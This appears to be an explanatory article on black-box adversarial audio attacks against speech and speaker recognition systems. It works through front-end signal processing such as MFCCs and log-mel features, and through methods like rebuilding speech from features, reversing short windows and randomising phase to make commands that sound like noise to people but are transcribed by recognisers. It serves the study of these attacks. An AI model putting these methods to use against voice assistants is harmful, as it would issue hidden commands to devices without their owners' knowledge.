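# Black-box audio attacks on the preprocessing and feature extraction of speech and speaker recognition systems

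## What happens to speech before a model receives it?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and speaker recognition identifies who is talking. Both depend on a learned model, today usually a neural network. Before the recording reaches the model, most systems pass it through a front end, a chain of ordinary signal processing that filters the sound, cuts it into short slices and reduces each slice to a list of numbers called features.

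An audio attack deliberately alters a recording so that a speech or speaker recognition system gives a wrong answer or responds to sound that no listener would take for speech. Much of the research on these attacks concerns the model. In two 2019 papers, a University of Florida group instead based its attacks on the front end, which handles preprocessing and feature extraction, because its steps are publicly known and similar across systems. Whether this approach can work depends on what information the front end discards.

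### Phonemes, vowels and formants

Phonemes are the separate sounds that make up words. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, count 44 in English. In a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate at a fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and produce weaker waves at its multiples, called harmonics. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, give the example of a 115 Hz (cycles per second) vibration with harmonics at 230, 345, 460 Hz and so on. The throat and mouth then strengthen some of these frequencies and damp others, depending on where the tongue and lips are. The strengthened bands are called formants, and the lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In Jurafsky and Martin's sample spectra, these two are at 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817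 Hz for "moo". Higher formants depend more on the build of the speaker's vocal tract than on the vowel.

Consonants look different from vowels. A fricative such as *s* or *f* is made by forcing air through a narrow gap. Its energy spreads over a wide range of frequencies, mostly above 1,000 Hz, without strong peaks. A stop such as *t* is a short silence followed by a burst.

### From air pressure to frames

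Suppose somebody takes two seconds to say "turn off the heat" into a microphone. The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. At 16,000 measurements (samples) a second, a common rate for microphone speech, the recording becomes 32,000 numbers. The converter rounds each measurement, typically to a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767.

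A wave needs at least two samples per cycle to register correctly, so the highest frequency a recording can hold, 8,000 Hz in this case, is half its sampling rate. If a higher tone reaches the converter, it can produce a false copy at a lower frequency, called an alias. At 8,000 samples a second, for example, a 5,000 Hz tone can produce exactly the same numbers as a 3,000 Hz tone. *Speech Signal Analysis* (Shimodaira and Bell, 2021) therefore places an analogue low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies, ahead of the converter.

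Many systems filter the audio again in software. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, put the usual cut-off at 8,000 Hz or above. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues place most of the frequencies in speech between 300 and 3,000 Hz, while Jurafsky and Martin say that most of its information lies below 10,000 Hz. These figures are compatible because the upper range can contain little energy and still help distinguish one fricative from another. Telephone networks traditionally carry only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which preserves the first two formants of a vowel but removes much of the hiss in the *f* of "off".

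The recording may then need resampling, because a model trained at one sampling rate expects input at that rate. Going down from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second removes everything between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, and going back up adds samples without restoring those frequencies. In *Modified Mel Filter Bank to Compute MFCC of Subsampled Speech*, Bhuvanagiri and Kopparapu (2014) trained a recogniser on speech at 16,000 samples a second and tested it on recordings with every second sample removed. It got 81.63% of words right on the full recordings. On the reduced recordings, it got 11.90% with the best of six earlier ways of computing the features, and 77.62% with a version that kept each frequency band where it had been in training. The missing samples therefore account for only about four points of the roughly seventy-point drop, and the rest comes from features being in the wrong places. The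 test was small (773 words) and used an older kind of recogniser, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Noise removal varies more between systems than any other step. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Wiener filter, which reduces each frequency in proportion to its estimated share of noise, and a filter that adapts as the recording goes on. Depending on the system, this step can also cut faint parts of the speech. Voice activity detection then keeps only the stretches whose energy exceeds a threshold, which removes pauses.

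Many front ends also apply pre-emphasis, which boosts high frequencies by subtracting most of the previous sample from each one:

x′(n) = x(n) − α·x(n−1), with α between 0.95 and 0.99

This tilts the balance between low and high frequencies and discards essentially nothing.

Finally, the front end cuts the recording into overlapping frames. A frame typically lasts 25 ms, and a new one starts every 10 ms. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples, and the two-second command yields 198 complete frames. The frame length is a compromise because a longer frame separates close frequencies better but shows less precisely when a sound changes.

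### One frame in numbers

A toy frame of eight samples, at 8,000 samples a second and without pre-emphasis, is enough to show the arithmetic:

0, 3, 2, 3, 0, −3, −2, −3

A frame cut out abruptly has jumps at its edges, and the next step would register those as frequencies that the speaker never produced. The front end therefore multiplies the frame by a window that fades towards both ends. The usual choice is the Hamming window, which for a frame of L samples is

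w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46·cos(2πn/L), for n = 0, 1, …, L−1

With L = 8, the weights rise from 0.08 to 1 in the middle and then fall again, and the frame becomes 0, 0.64, 1.08, 2.60, 0, −2.60, −1.08, −0.64. (These and later figures are calculated from unrounded values.) Fading the edges loses little, because a sample near the edge of one frame is well inside another.

Next comes the discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, which rewrites the frame as a sum of waves of different frequencies. With x(n) now standing for the windowed samples and N for their number,

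X(k) = Σₙ x(n)·e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1

where j is the square root of −1. Entry k belongs to the frequency k times the sampling rate divided by N, so the toy frame gives steps of 1,000 Hz and a real 400-sample frame steps of 40 Hz. Each entry is a complex number a + bj. Its length is the magnitude of that wave, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where in its cycle the wave begins.

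Abdullah and colleagues, in the hidden-voice paper, call this transform many-to-one, meaning that different sounds can give the same result. Strictly that is not so. The DFT is reversible, and the exact samples can still come back from it. The loss happens one step later, when the front end keeps only the magnitude:

|X(k)| = √(a² + b²)

Taking the magnitudes discards the phase. If all eight samples change sign, every DFT entry changes sign too, but the magnitudes stay the same. Shimodaira and Bell describe phase as unimportant for speech recognition but add that not everyone agrees. The upper half of the entries mirrors the lower half, so eight samples leave five distinct magnitudes, and 400 samples leave 201. Most front ends then square the magnitudes to get power.

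The frequencies are still evenly spaced. The mel scale instead imitates human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.

mel(f) = 1127·ln(1 + f/700)

On it, the stretch from 1,000 to about 3,430 Hz counts for as much as the stretch from 0 to 1,000 Hz. The front end lays a row of overlapping triangular filters along this scale, each with its peak at a centre frequency c(m) and its feet at the centres on either side. The weight that filter m gives to frequency f is

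(f − c(m−1)) / (c(m) − c(m−1)) on the rising side,

(c(m+1) − f) / (c(m+1) − c(m)) on the falling side,

and zero elsewhere. Its output is the weighted sum of the powers:

Y(m) = Σₖ Wₘ(k)·|X(k)|²

Three filters spread evenly in mels between 0 and 4,000 Hz have their centres at about 427, 1,114 and 2,220 Hz. For the toy frame they give this:

| Frequency (Hz) | DFT value | Magnitude | Power | Weight in filter 1 | Weight in filter 2 | Weight in filter 3 |
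|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −6.74j | 6.74 | 45.46 | 0.166 | 0.834 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 3.90j | 3.90 | 15.24 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.801 |
| 3,000 | −2.42j | 2.42 | 5.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter output | | | | 7.53 | 40.95 | 15.50 |

(The original eight samples contain nothing at 2,000 Hz. The window put that entry there, since fading the edges spreads each frequency into its neighbours. In a real frame the neighbours are only 40 Hz away and the effect matters less.)

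This step removes fine frequency detail. The third output, 15.50, can't be separated into the parts that came from 2,000 Hz and 3,000 Hz. In real speech, the filters smooth over the separate harmonics of the voice but preserve the broad shape made by the formants. The online *Speech Recognition Course* describes removing the harmonic variation as one purpose of this step.

Last, the front end takes the logarithm of each output, which gives 2.02, 3.71 and 2.74. These are the frame's log-mel values, and the values of all frames side by side form the log-mel spectrogram. Real systems use more filters. Jurafsky and Martin give 80 or 128 as typical, while Shimodaira and Bell give 20 to 40 for older systems.

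The logarithm also turns a change of volume into a constant added to every log-mel value. Doubling every sample quadruples each power, which raises each value by ln 4, or 1.39, so the frame's values become 3.41, 5.10 and 4.13. Some front ends then subtract each feature's average over the whole recording, which removes the constant and the absolute scale. The scale remains if the system subtracts only an average fixed in training.

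Many systems stop at the log-mel values. Others compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, by applying a cosine transform to the M log-mel values, numbered from 0:

c(i) = Σₘ ln Y(m)·cos(i·(m + 0.5)·π/M), summed over m = 0, …, M−1

For the toy frame this gives 8.47, −0.63 and −1.33. The first coefficient reflects the overall level. Doubling the volume raises it but doesn't change the other two, because their cosines add up to zero. A system that kept all the coefficients could reverse this step, but most keep only about the first twelve, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum. They drop the rest, which describe its finer detail, including what remains of the pitch. Older recognisers add an energy value to make thirteen numbers, then add the rates at which these change from frame to frame and the rates at which those rates change, for a total of 39. The MFCC version therefore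 reduces a frame from 400 samples to 201 magnitudes, then to a few dozen log-mel values, and then to twelve coefficients. No calculation can recover the original samples from those twelve.

### Same features, different answers

Some recent systems learn their own features from the waveform. Others keep the classical steps, which serve both speech and speaker recognition. Bhuvanagiri and Kopparapu describe MFCCs as probably the most common representation in both. The model in a speech recogniser maps the sequence of features to letters, phonemes or words, while in a speaker identification system it maps them to one name from a list of people whose voices it has learned. In the scheme described in the hidden-voice paper, the model assigns each slice of the recording to a speaker and picks the speaker with the most slices. If three slices out of five are assigned to Anna and two to Ben, the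 answer is Anna. The same features can show both what was said and who said it because the shape of the spectrum reflects the position of the tongue as well as the build of the throat and mouth. Training determines which of the two the model uses.

An identification system decides which of many people is speaking. A verification system instead receives a claim ("this is Anna"), compares the recording with a stored sample of Anna's voice, and accepts the claim if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An identification error means naming the wrong person, while a verification error means rejecting the real Anna or accepting somebody else as her. A result on one task does not necessarily hold for the other.

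### Measures of error and of change

The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate, WER. An introductory lesson titled *Module 1* defines it as

WER = (substituted + inserted + missing words) / (words in the correct transcript)

If a recogniser transcribes "turn off the heat" as "turn of the heat now", it has substituted one word and added another, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/4, or 50%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough figures for systems of 2023–24: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded from a distance. Any test of an altered recording needs a baseline of this kind, since the recogniser would have made some errors on the unaltered recording too.

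WER also counts every word error equally. "Turn on the heat" scores only 25%, half the rate of the harmless garble above, even though it reverses the command. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm for better evaluation of modern speech recognition systems* (2025) similarly argues that the overall rate hides errors in names and rare terms, which matter more than errors in common words.

Two other measures describe how far an altered recording x′ departs from the original x. The mean squared error, MSE, averages the squared differences between samples:

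MSE = (1/N)·Σₙ (x(n) − x′(n))²

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, sets the power of the original, P = (1/N)·Σₙ x(n)², against the power of the change, which is the same thing as the MSE, and expresses the result in decibels:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(P / MSE)

The toy frame has a power of 5.5. Changing its 2 to 3 and its −2 to −3 gives an MSE of 0.25 and an SNR of 13.4 dB. A higher SNR means a smaller change. Doubling the amplitude of both the original and the changed frame quadruples the MSE but doesn't change the SNR, so SNR is better for comparing recordings of different loudness.

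Neither MSE nor SNR measures what people hear, so only a test with listeners can settle whether a change is audible. Chen and colleagues warn that SNR reflects only how much the signal changed, not how listeners perceive it. In an extreme case, flipping every sign in the toy frame gives an MSE of 22 and an SNR of −6 dB, meaning the change has four times the power of the speech, yet a recording with every sign flipped normally sounds the same as before.

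### The vocabulary of attacks

A black-box attack is one made without knowledge of the target model's design or weights. The attacker may be able to query the model by submitting recordings and reading its outputs, or may have no access to it at all. Papers differ on how much else the attacker may know. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who know nothing about the system, and call an attack "gray box" when the attacker knows some of its modules. Both Florida papers call an attack black-box if the attacker knows how speech processing generally works but nothing about the particular model. This definition suits attacks on the front end, which start from only that general knowledge.

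An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong output, such as a garbled transcript or the wrong speaker's name. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the specific output the attacker chose. An attack transfers when a recording altered to attack one system also works on another. An untargeted attack can transfer even if the two systems make different mistakes.

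## Why might one altered recording fool many different models?

A recogniser computes f(φ(x)), where the front end φ turns a recording x into features and the model f turns those features into a transcript or a speaker's name. An attacker who knows φ but not f may hope that one altered recording will fool every system that uses φ. Sometimes this follows logically for any f, but in other cases it depends on a guess about how models behave, which only tests can confirm.

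### When the features stay the same

Suppose an altered recording x′ sounds nothing like x, but φ(x′) = φ(x). Then any model f that receives only these features gives the same output for both recordings, f(φ(x′)) = f(φ(x)), regardless of its training. Flipping the signs in the toy frame is a simple example of a change that leaves the log-mel values the same, although people don't hear that change either.

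Each system gives the same output for the altered recording x′ as for the original, whether or not that output is correct. If one recogniser transcribes the original as "turn off the heat" and another transcribes it as "turn of the heat", each will repeat its own transcript for x′. For this reason, Abdullah and colleagues assume in the hidden-voice paper that the attacker starts from a recording that the target already transcribes correctly.

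An altered recording can fool systems with different front ends, because later stages can't restore a difference between two inputs that an earlier stage removed. Two recordings with the same DFT magnitudes in every frame therefore have the same log-mel values, whether the system uses 40 bands or 128, and the same MFCCs. An attacker reaches the most systems by making the recordings match at the earliest stage that discards information.

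The difficulty is that a match on one set of frames may not be a match on another. Take eight samples and a front end that cuts them into two frames of four, without a window:

1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1

Flipping the signs in the second frame gives

1, 2, 3, 4 | −4, −3, −2, −1

The magnitudes in both frames stay the same. But if a front end's frames start two samples later, one frame contains 3, 4, 4, 3 in the first version and 3, 4, −4, −3 in the second. Its magnitude at 0 Hz, which is the absolute value of the sum, drops from 14 to 0. Real front ends use overlapping frames, so even in a single system, a change of this kind would usually alter the magnitudes in the frames that span the join.

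Practical attacks therefore only come close to producing exactly equal features. Abdullah and colleagues call the feature vectors from their attack audio "virtually identical" to those from normal speech, but the systems stopped transcribing the audio once the distortion became too strong, which couldn't happen if the features were exactly equal. Randomising the phases also worked less well than reversing short stretches of sound, which the paper attributes to the attacker not knowing the target's DFT settings.

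If the altered recording's features are only close to the original's features, φ(x), the model f still gives the same output as long as the difference is smaller than the distance from φ(x) to the nearest point where f's output changes. That distance varies between models. Commands disguised as noise therefore work on many models mostly because each model gives the same output for identical features, and partly because each tolerates small differences in features.

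### When the features change

If x′ sounds like x to a listener but φ(x′) and φ(x) differ, whether the system makes an error depends on f.

Changing the 2 in the toy frame to 3 and the −2 to −3 moves its log-mel values from (2.02, 3.71, 2.74) to (2.32, 3.99, 2.58). Two simple models might both label a frame "vowel" if its second value exceeds its third by more than a threshold, which is 1.2 in one model and 1.5 in the other. The change raises the difference from 0.97 to 1.41, so only the first model changes its answer, although both received the same features.

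In the Kenansville paper, Abdullah and colleagues present the deletion attack, which removes the faintest components of a recording, as an attack on the stages before the model. Their central hypothesis, however, is that recognisers have learned to depend on parts of the audio that people don't need to understand speech. If a model didn't depend on those parts, removing them would change the features but do no harm.

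One of their own experiments points the same way. They gave original and altered recordings to an open-source version of Deep Speech 2, a neural recogniser that takes spectrograms as input. At each of its thirteen layers they measured the size of the change relative to the original activation:

Δh = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where h(x) is the layer's output for recording x and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The change was largest in the convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over the spectrogram. It shrank in the recurrent layers, which carry context from one moment to the next, but enough of it reached the output to alter the transcript. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the weakness.

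These layers do work similar to MFCC processing, so one could call them a learned front end. But they belong to f, and another team training the same design on other speech would get different filters. The experiment also covers only one model. A large change in a layer shows where the alteration has an effect, but it doesn't prove that this layer causes the error.

"Attacking the front end" therefore accurately describes an attack that leaves the features unchanged, but only loosely describes the deletion attack. Knowledge of signal processing suggests what to delete, but the error happens in the model. Earlier results do not settle whether such errors transfer to other models. Chen and colleagues report successful transfer between speech recognisers and dispute a rival review's finding that attempts "almost universally fail".

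### Too invariant or too sensitive

Research on image classifiers offers a theory of both failures. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, compare a classifier D with an "oracle" o, which gives the right answer and in practice is usually a human judge. In an invariance-based adversarial example x* of an input x, the right answer changes but the system doesn't react:

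G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Here G can be the final decision or the output of an earlier layer. In a perturbation-based example, the classifier changes its decision and gets it wrong:

D(x*) ≠ D(x) and D(x*) ≠ o(x*)

Usually the right answer stays the same, so the classifier has reacted to a change that doesn't matter. The first definition doesn't require G to be learned, so it also applies to φ. A command that sounds like noise then exploits too much invariance in φ, while the deletion attack exploits too much sensitivity.

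The same recording can fit both descriptions, depending on what it is compared with. A disguised command sounds drastically different from the original spoken command, but the system ignores the change. To listeners it sounds like ordinary noise, which the system would not transcribe, so they miss a difference that the system detects.

To show how much a trained model can ignore, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that loses no information until its last step, so that they could run it backwards. They took the class scores from one image and all the remaining internal values from another, and computed the image that would produce this combination. The results looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the scores of the first, for all 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection of photographs. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network,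 with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A version of the attack had similar success on ResNet152, another standard network, which can't be run backwards.

They trace the problem partly to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a model for finding enough clues to separate the classes but gives it no reason to use the rest. What a system ignores affects whether an attack transfers to other systems. All systems that use the same published formula for feature extraction, φ, ignore the same things at that stage, but what the trained model, f, ignores depends on its training and may well differ between models.

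*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition. The change must stay below a set size, and the oracle must give the altered input a new label. Inputs that people can't label go into a "garbage class" and don't count. Commands that sound like noise fail both conditions, so the paper's results apply to them only by analogy.

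Its main argument concerns how to measure the size of a change. A distance measure is "aligned" with human judgement if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. For sound, MSE fails this test. Flipping the signs of the toy frame gives an MSE of 22 without an audible change, while replacing the frame with silence gives only 5.5. A recogniser that gave the same answer for every change up to 22 would have to transcribe silence as speech. One that tolerated only changes below 5.5 would have no guarantee of handling the flipped recording. With a misaligned measure, any limit leaves one problem or the other. (A log-mel front end happens to solve this particular case, because it ignores the sign altogether. Most of what φ ignores is harmless in ordinary use, and helpful.)

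Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes of that size matched the judges' labels on just 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of up to 0.4 never alter what a digit is. Every classifier made robust to small changes also did worse than an ordinary one on the successful edits, consistent with the earlier finding in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019).

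If speech models behave the same way, training one to ignore small alterations could make it worse at detecting small differences that matter, such as the one between "on" and "off". However, neither paper tested audio, and digits are much simpler than speech. Regardless, training f cannot restore a difference that φ has removed.

### Noise that a model recognises as a word

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, a neuroscience study that included speech, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural networks ignore the same differences as people do. They created "model metamers", which are sounds or images that differ physically from an original but produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a model.

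To make each synthetic clip, the researchers recorded a model's activity for a real speech clip, then adjusted white noise step by step until it produced matching activity at the chosen stage. They kept the result only if the match was far better than chance and the model gave both clips the same label. The two networks in the main speech experiment had learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Both began with a fixed "cochleagram", which represents sound energy over time and frequency in a way that imitates the inner ear. Twenty listeners then tried to identify the words, choosing from a list of 793.

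Listeners' recognition fell sharply for metamers matched at late stages, which sounded like noise even though the models still recognised them. For most of the models studied, metamers matched at early stages remained fully recognisable to listeners and resembled the original.

This confirms that a model can recognize a word in audio that people hear as noise, but it places most of the discrepancy late in f, whereas the hidden-voice attack relies on φ. Both findings can be right because Feather and colleagues did not search for metamers that sound different to people. An attacker searches for exactly those, and can succeed even if most recordings with matching early features sound like speech.

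They also tested whether each model's metamers transferred to the other models. The other models generally could not recognise late-stage metamers from a standard image network, which means that much of what each model ignores is specific to that model. Metamers from a standard speech network transferred better. Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all their auditory models share the same cochleagram stage, as one would expect from the f(φ(x)) argument. But these models were also variants of just two designs trained to recognise speech, which could explain the result equally well.

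The metamers that other models recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised too. This is a problem for an attacker, because sounds made by matching the late stages of one model were rarely both noise to people and a word to other models. An attacker can avoid this problem by matching sounds at a front end that all the targets share.

Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately altered inputs, made the metamers more recognisable to both people and other models. In the speech networks, it helped more when the alterations were made to the cochleagram than to the waveform. This is compatible with the MNIST results, even though hardened models there responded to less of what people see, because the two experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues looked at final decisions under changes of limited size, and they note that their result implies nothing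 about a model's internal layers.

### How similar are real front ends?

All of this matters for transfer only if systems do share φ. In the Kenansville paper, Abdullah and colleagues describe the stages before the model as "quite similar across systems". The hidden-voice paper lists the features used by each of its twelve targets, which gives some idea of how much they knew in 2019:

| Features | Systems |
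|---|---|
| MFCC | Kaldi (two versions), Sphinx |
| Log-mel (listed as "MFSC") | Intel Neon DeepSpeech |
| Learned by the model ("end-to-end") | Mozilla DeepSpeech |
| Unknown | Speech services from Google, Bing, IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai; two Azure speaker recognition services |

Seven of the twelve front ends were commercial and undisclosed, so their resemblance to the public ones is inferred. The successful attacks on these systems only partly support that inference. An approximate resemblance would be enough for an attack to succeed, because the attacker could try several versions of a recording on each system and keep one that worked.

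The Mozilla DeepSpeech entry also needs caution. The hidden-voice paper cites it as proof that the attack works on a system without predefined signal processing, but also says DeepSpeech takes spectrograms as input. The Kenansville paper says the version tested there used MFCCs. Either way, a fixed formula had discarded the phase before the model received anything, so this test provides little evidence about models that work directly on the waveform.

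According to a review by Chen and colleagues, log-mel values were replacing MFCCs as features by 2021, because neural networks can handle the overlap between neighbouring bands that the cosine transform was meant to remove. Without that transform, the features keep more detail, so fewer recordings share the same ones. Recordings whose DFT magnitudes match still do.

*Sok*, a 2024 review of voice-controlled systems by Xu, Wu and colleagues, still lists four common feature extraction methods: the DFT taken frame by frame, MFCCs, linear predictive coding (which describes each sample in terms of the ones before it) and perceptual linear prediction (a related method adjusted to human hearing). The last three discard phase in their usual forms, and the DFT does too if a system keeps only the magnitudes. Settings vary more between systems. Xu and colleagues describe filters that keep only 300 to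 3,400 Hz, which would remove a 5,000 Hz tone. The hidden-voice paper assumes a cut-off of at least 8,000 Hz, which would let the same tone reach the model.

Some widely used later systems have kept the classical steps. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, takes audio at 16,000 samples a second and computes log-mel values from frames of the typical length and spacing. Its first versions used 80 bands, and large-v3 uses 128. Although the two sets of features differ, both are computed from the same DFT magnitudes, so two recordings with matching magnitudes would also have matching features in either version.

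Models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, which Facebook's researchers introduced in 2020, take the waveform itself as input, also at 16,000 samples a second. For these models, φ does little more than resample the audio and adjust its level. It still removes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, but it keeps the phase. Two such models may learn in training to ignore phase to different degrees, so one would have to test whether a recording with altered phases fools both.

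## How can audio that sounds like noise still be transcribed as speech?

A hidden command is audio that listeners hear as noise but a recogniser transcribes as speech. Such audio can exist because the recogniser's front end discards much of what people hear. The earliest method exploited this loss by computing the features of a spoken command and building a new sound from those features alone.

### Rebuilding speech from MFCCs

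Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, tried this on Google Now, then the voice assistant on Android phones. Their program computed the MFCCs of a recorded command, then reversed each step to produce a new waveform. A recogniser should compute much the same MFCCs from the new sound, but listeners can no longer hear whatever the MFCCs left out.

The toy frame shows what disappears. Its log-mel values, 2.02, 3.71 and 2.74, gave the coefficients 8.47, −0.63 and −1.33. With all three coefficients, the cosine transform can be undone exactly:

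ln Y(m) = c(0)/M + (2/M)·Σᵢ c(i)·cos(i·(m + 0.5)·π/M), summed over i = 1, …, M−1

If the program keeps only the first two coefficients, the formula gives 2.46, 2.82 and 3.19, and the peak in the middle band is gone. The program must then divide the energy of each band among the separate frequencies that the mel filters merged. It must also give every frequency a phase, which the features don't contain. The reconstruction adds noise, and the result sounds mangled.

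Vaidya and colleagues tuned four settings: the length of the frames, their spacing, the number of mel bands and the number of coefficients kept. Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105 in total. The team then narrowed these down, preferring the ones that online listeners found hardest to understand. All the selected versions of their five commands worked on a Samsung Galaxy S4 about 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room.

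The listeners came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned a bonus for correct transcripts. More than 95% transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. For the mangled version, the median answer had as many phoneme errors as the phrase has phonemes. (The paper gives that number as two, but "OK Google" has two words and eight phonemes.) Some people wrote "cookie coo coo" or "I can't go back", though one wrote "Open Google". Longer commands were easier to make out, probably because a few recognisable words help a listener guess the rest.

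In 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack under harder conditions in *Hidden Voice Commands*. They placed the loudspeakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's recogniser, while other speakers played recorded background noise. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the audio, making it clearer if the recogniser fails and more distorted if a person can still understand it. Each figure for the phones below comes from 40 plays, and each figure for listeners comes from 260 to 456 transcripts.

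| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | Listeners, normal | Listeners, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

"OK Google" was the only command that became much harder for people to understand while the phones recognised it no less often. The phones recognised the disguised "Call 911" less than half as often as the normal version, and nearly all listeners understood it. Carlini and colleagues had thought this clip was unintelligible before they tested it. They attribute the error partly to the difficulty of judging a clip when you already know its words, and suggest several rounds of testing with new listeners.

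### Reversing a whole frame

Rebuilding audio from MFCCs makes the speech harder for both machines and people to recognise. In their 2019 paper on hidden voice attacks, Abdullah and colleagues instead altered the waveform directly, using four changes that a recogniser should ignore: reversing short windows, randomising phase, adding high tones and speeding up the speech.

The reversal, which they call time domain inversion, cuts the recording into short windows and puts the samples of each window in reverse order. When a window coincides with a whole frame, the DFT magnitudes stay exactly the same. To see this, let y(n) = x(N−1−n) be the reversed frame. Its DFT is

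Y(k) = Σₙ x(N−1−n)·e^(−j2πkn/N)

Writing m for N−1−n turns this into

Y(k) = e^(−j2πk(N−1)/N) · Σₘ x(m)·e^(j2πkm/N)

The sum on the right is the DFT of the original frame with the sign of the exponent reversed. Since the samples are real numbers, the sum equals a − bj wherever X(k) equals a + bj, and both have length √(a² + b²). The factor in front has length 1, so |Y(k)| = |X(k)| for every k.

The argument still holds with a window function whose weights are the same forwards and backwards, such as a symmetric Hamming window. The Hamming formula given earlier is one sample off from perfect symmetry, which makes little difference in a 400-sample frame.

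Reversing a frame in pieces is another matter, as six samples are enough to show:

| Version | Samples | DFT magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Reversed as a whole | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Reversed in pairs | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1.73, 1, 0, 1, 1.73 |

The shortest windows that worked in the 2019 playback tests lasted 1.00 to 3.36 ms, so a 25 ms frame would hold about 7 to 25 of them, a case the proof does not cover.

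### Why much shorter windows can still work

Abdullah and colleagues argue only that reversal preserves the spectrum. A calculation with a single steady tone suggests why reversal preserves the spectrum closely enough even in short windows.

A tone played backwards is still a tone of the same frequency, with a different phase. Reversing each window therefore keeps the frequency inside it and creates a jump at every join. With windows of T seconds, the joins recur every T seconds, and a tone of f Hz becomes a set of tones at

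|m/T − f| Hz, for every whole number m, including zero and negative numbers

Relative to the original, each has the amplitude

|sin(πu)/(πu)|, with u = 2fT − m

which is 1 when u = 0. The strongest of these tones always lies within 1/(2T) of the original frequency. For a 25 ms window that is at most 20 Hz, half the spacing between the DFT entries of a 400-sample frame. For a 3.36 ms window it is about 149 Hz, and for a 1 ms window 500 Hz.

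Take two tones at the formant frequencies of the vowel in "tea", 268 and 2,416 Hz:

| Window length | 268 Hz becomes mainly | 2,416 Hz becomes mainly |
|---|---|---|
| 3.36 ms | 327 Hz (94% of the amplitude) | 2,346 Hz (91%) |
| 1 ms | 732 Hz (68%) and 268 Hz (59%) | 2,584 Hz (95%) |

The effect of a shift depends on the width of the mel filters. If a front end spreads 40 filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, each covers about 120 Hz near 300 Hz and about 390 Hz near 2,500 Hz. With either window, the upper tone stays in the same filter or moves to a neighbouring one. The lower tone does the same with the longer window, but the 1 ms window moves much of its energy several filters away, where it looks like part of a different vowel.

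This fits what Abdullah and colleagues observed. No recogniser correctly transcribed a recording with windows shorter than 1.00 ms. If a recogniser correctly transcribed a recording at one window length, it also did so at every longer length they tried. Shorter windows produced stronger audible distortion. The windows didn't need to line up with the target's frames, which is consistent with the calculation because a frame contains many joins wherever it starts.

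Real speech contains many harmonics at once, so single tones only approximate it. The exact proof applies to long windows, which disguise the speech least, but windows of one or two milliseconds also depend on the model's tolerance for small differences in features.

### Random phases, high tones and faster speech

The program randomises phase by taking the DFT of each window, replacing every entry a + bj with another complex number of the same magnitude, and transforming the result back into samples. Abdullah and colleagues print the magnitude as √(a² + b²i), where i is the square root of −1, but this is a misprint for √(a² + b²). With a = 3 and b = 4, the correct formula gives 5, while the printed one gives a complex number.

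The frame 1, 2, 3, 4 has the DFT entries 10, −2 + 2j, −2 and −2 − 2j, with magnitudes 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. Suppose the program changes the second entry to 2.83. It must also change the fourth to 2.83, because the upper half of a DFT mirrors the lower half for any real-valued recording. Transforming back gives 3.41, 3, 0.59, 3. These samples differ from the original four but have the same DFT magnitudes. As with reversal, the match is exact only for a frame that coincides with the window.

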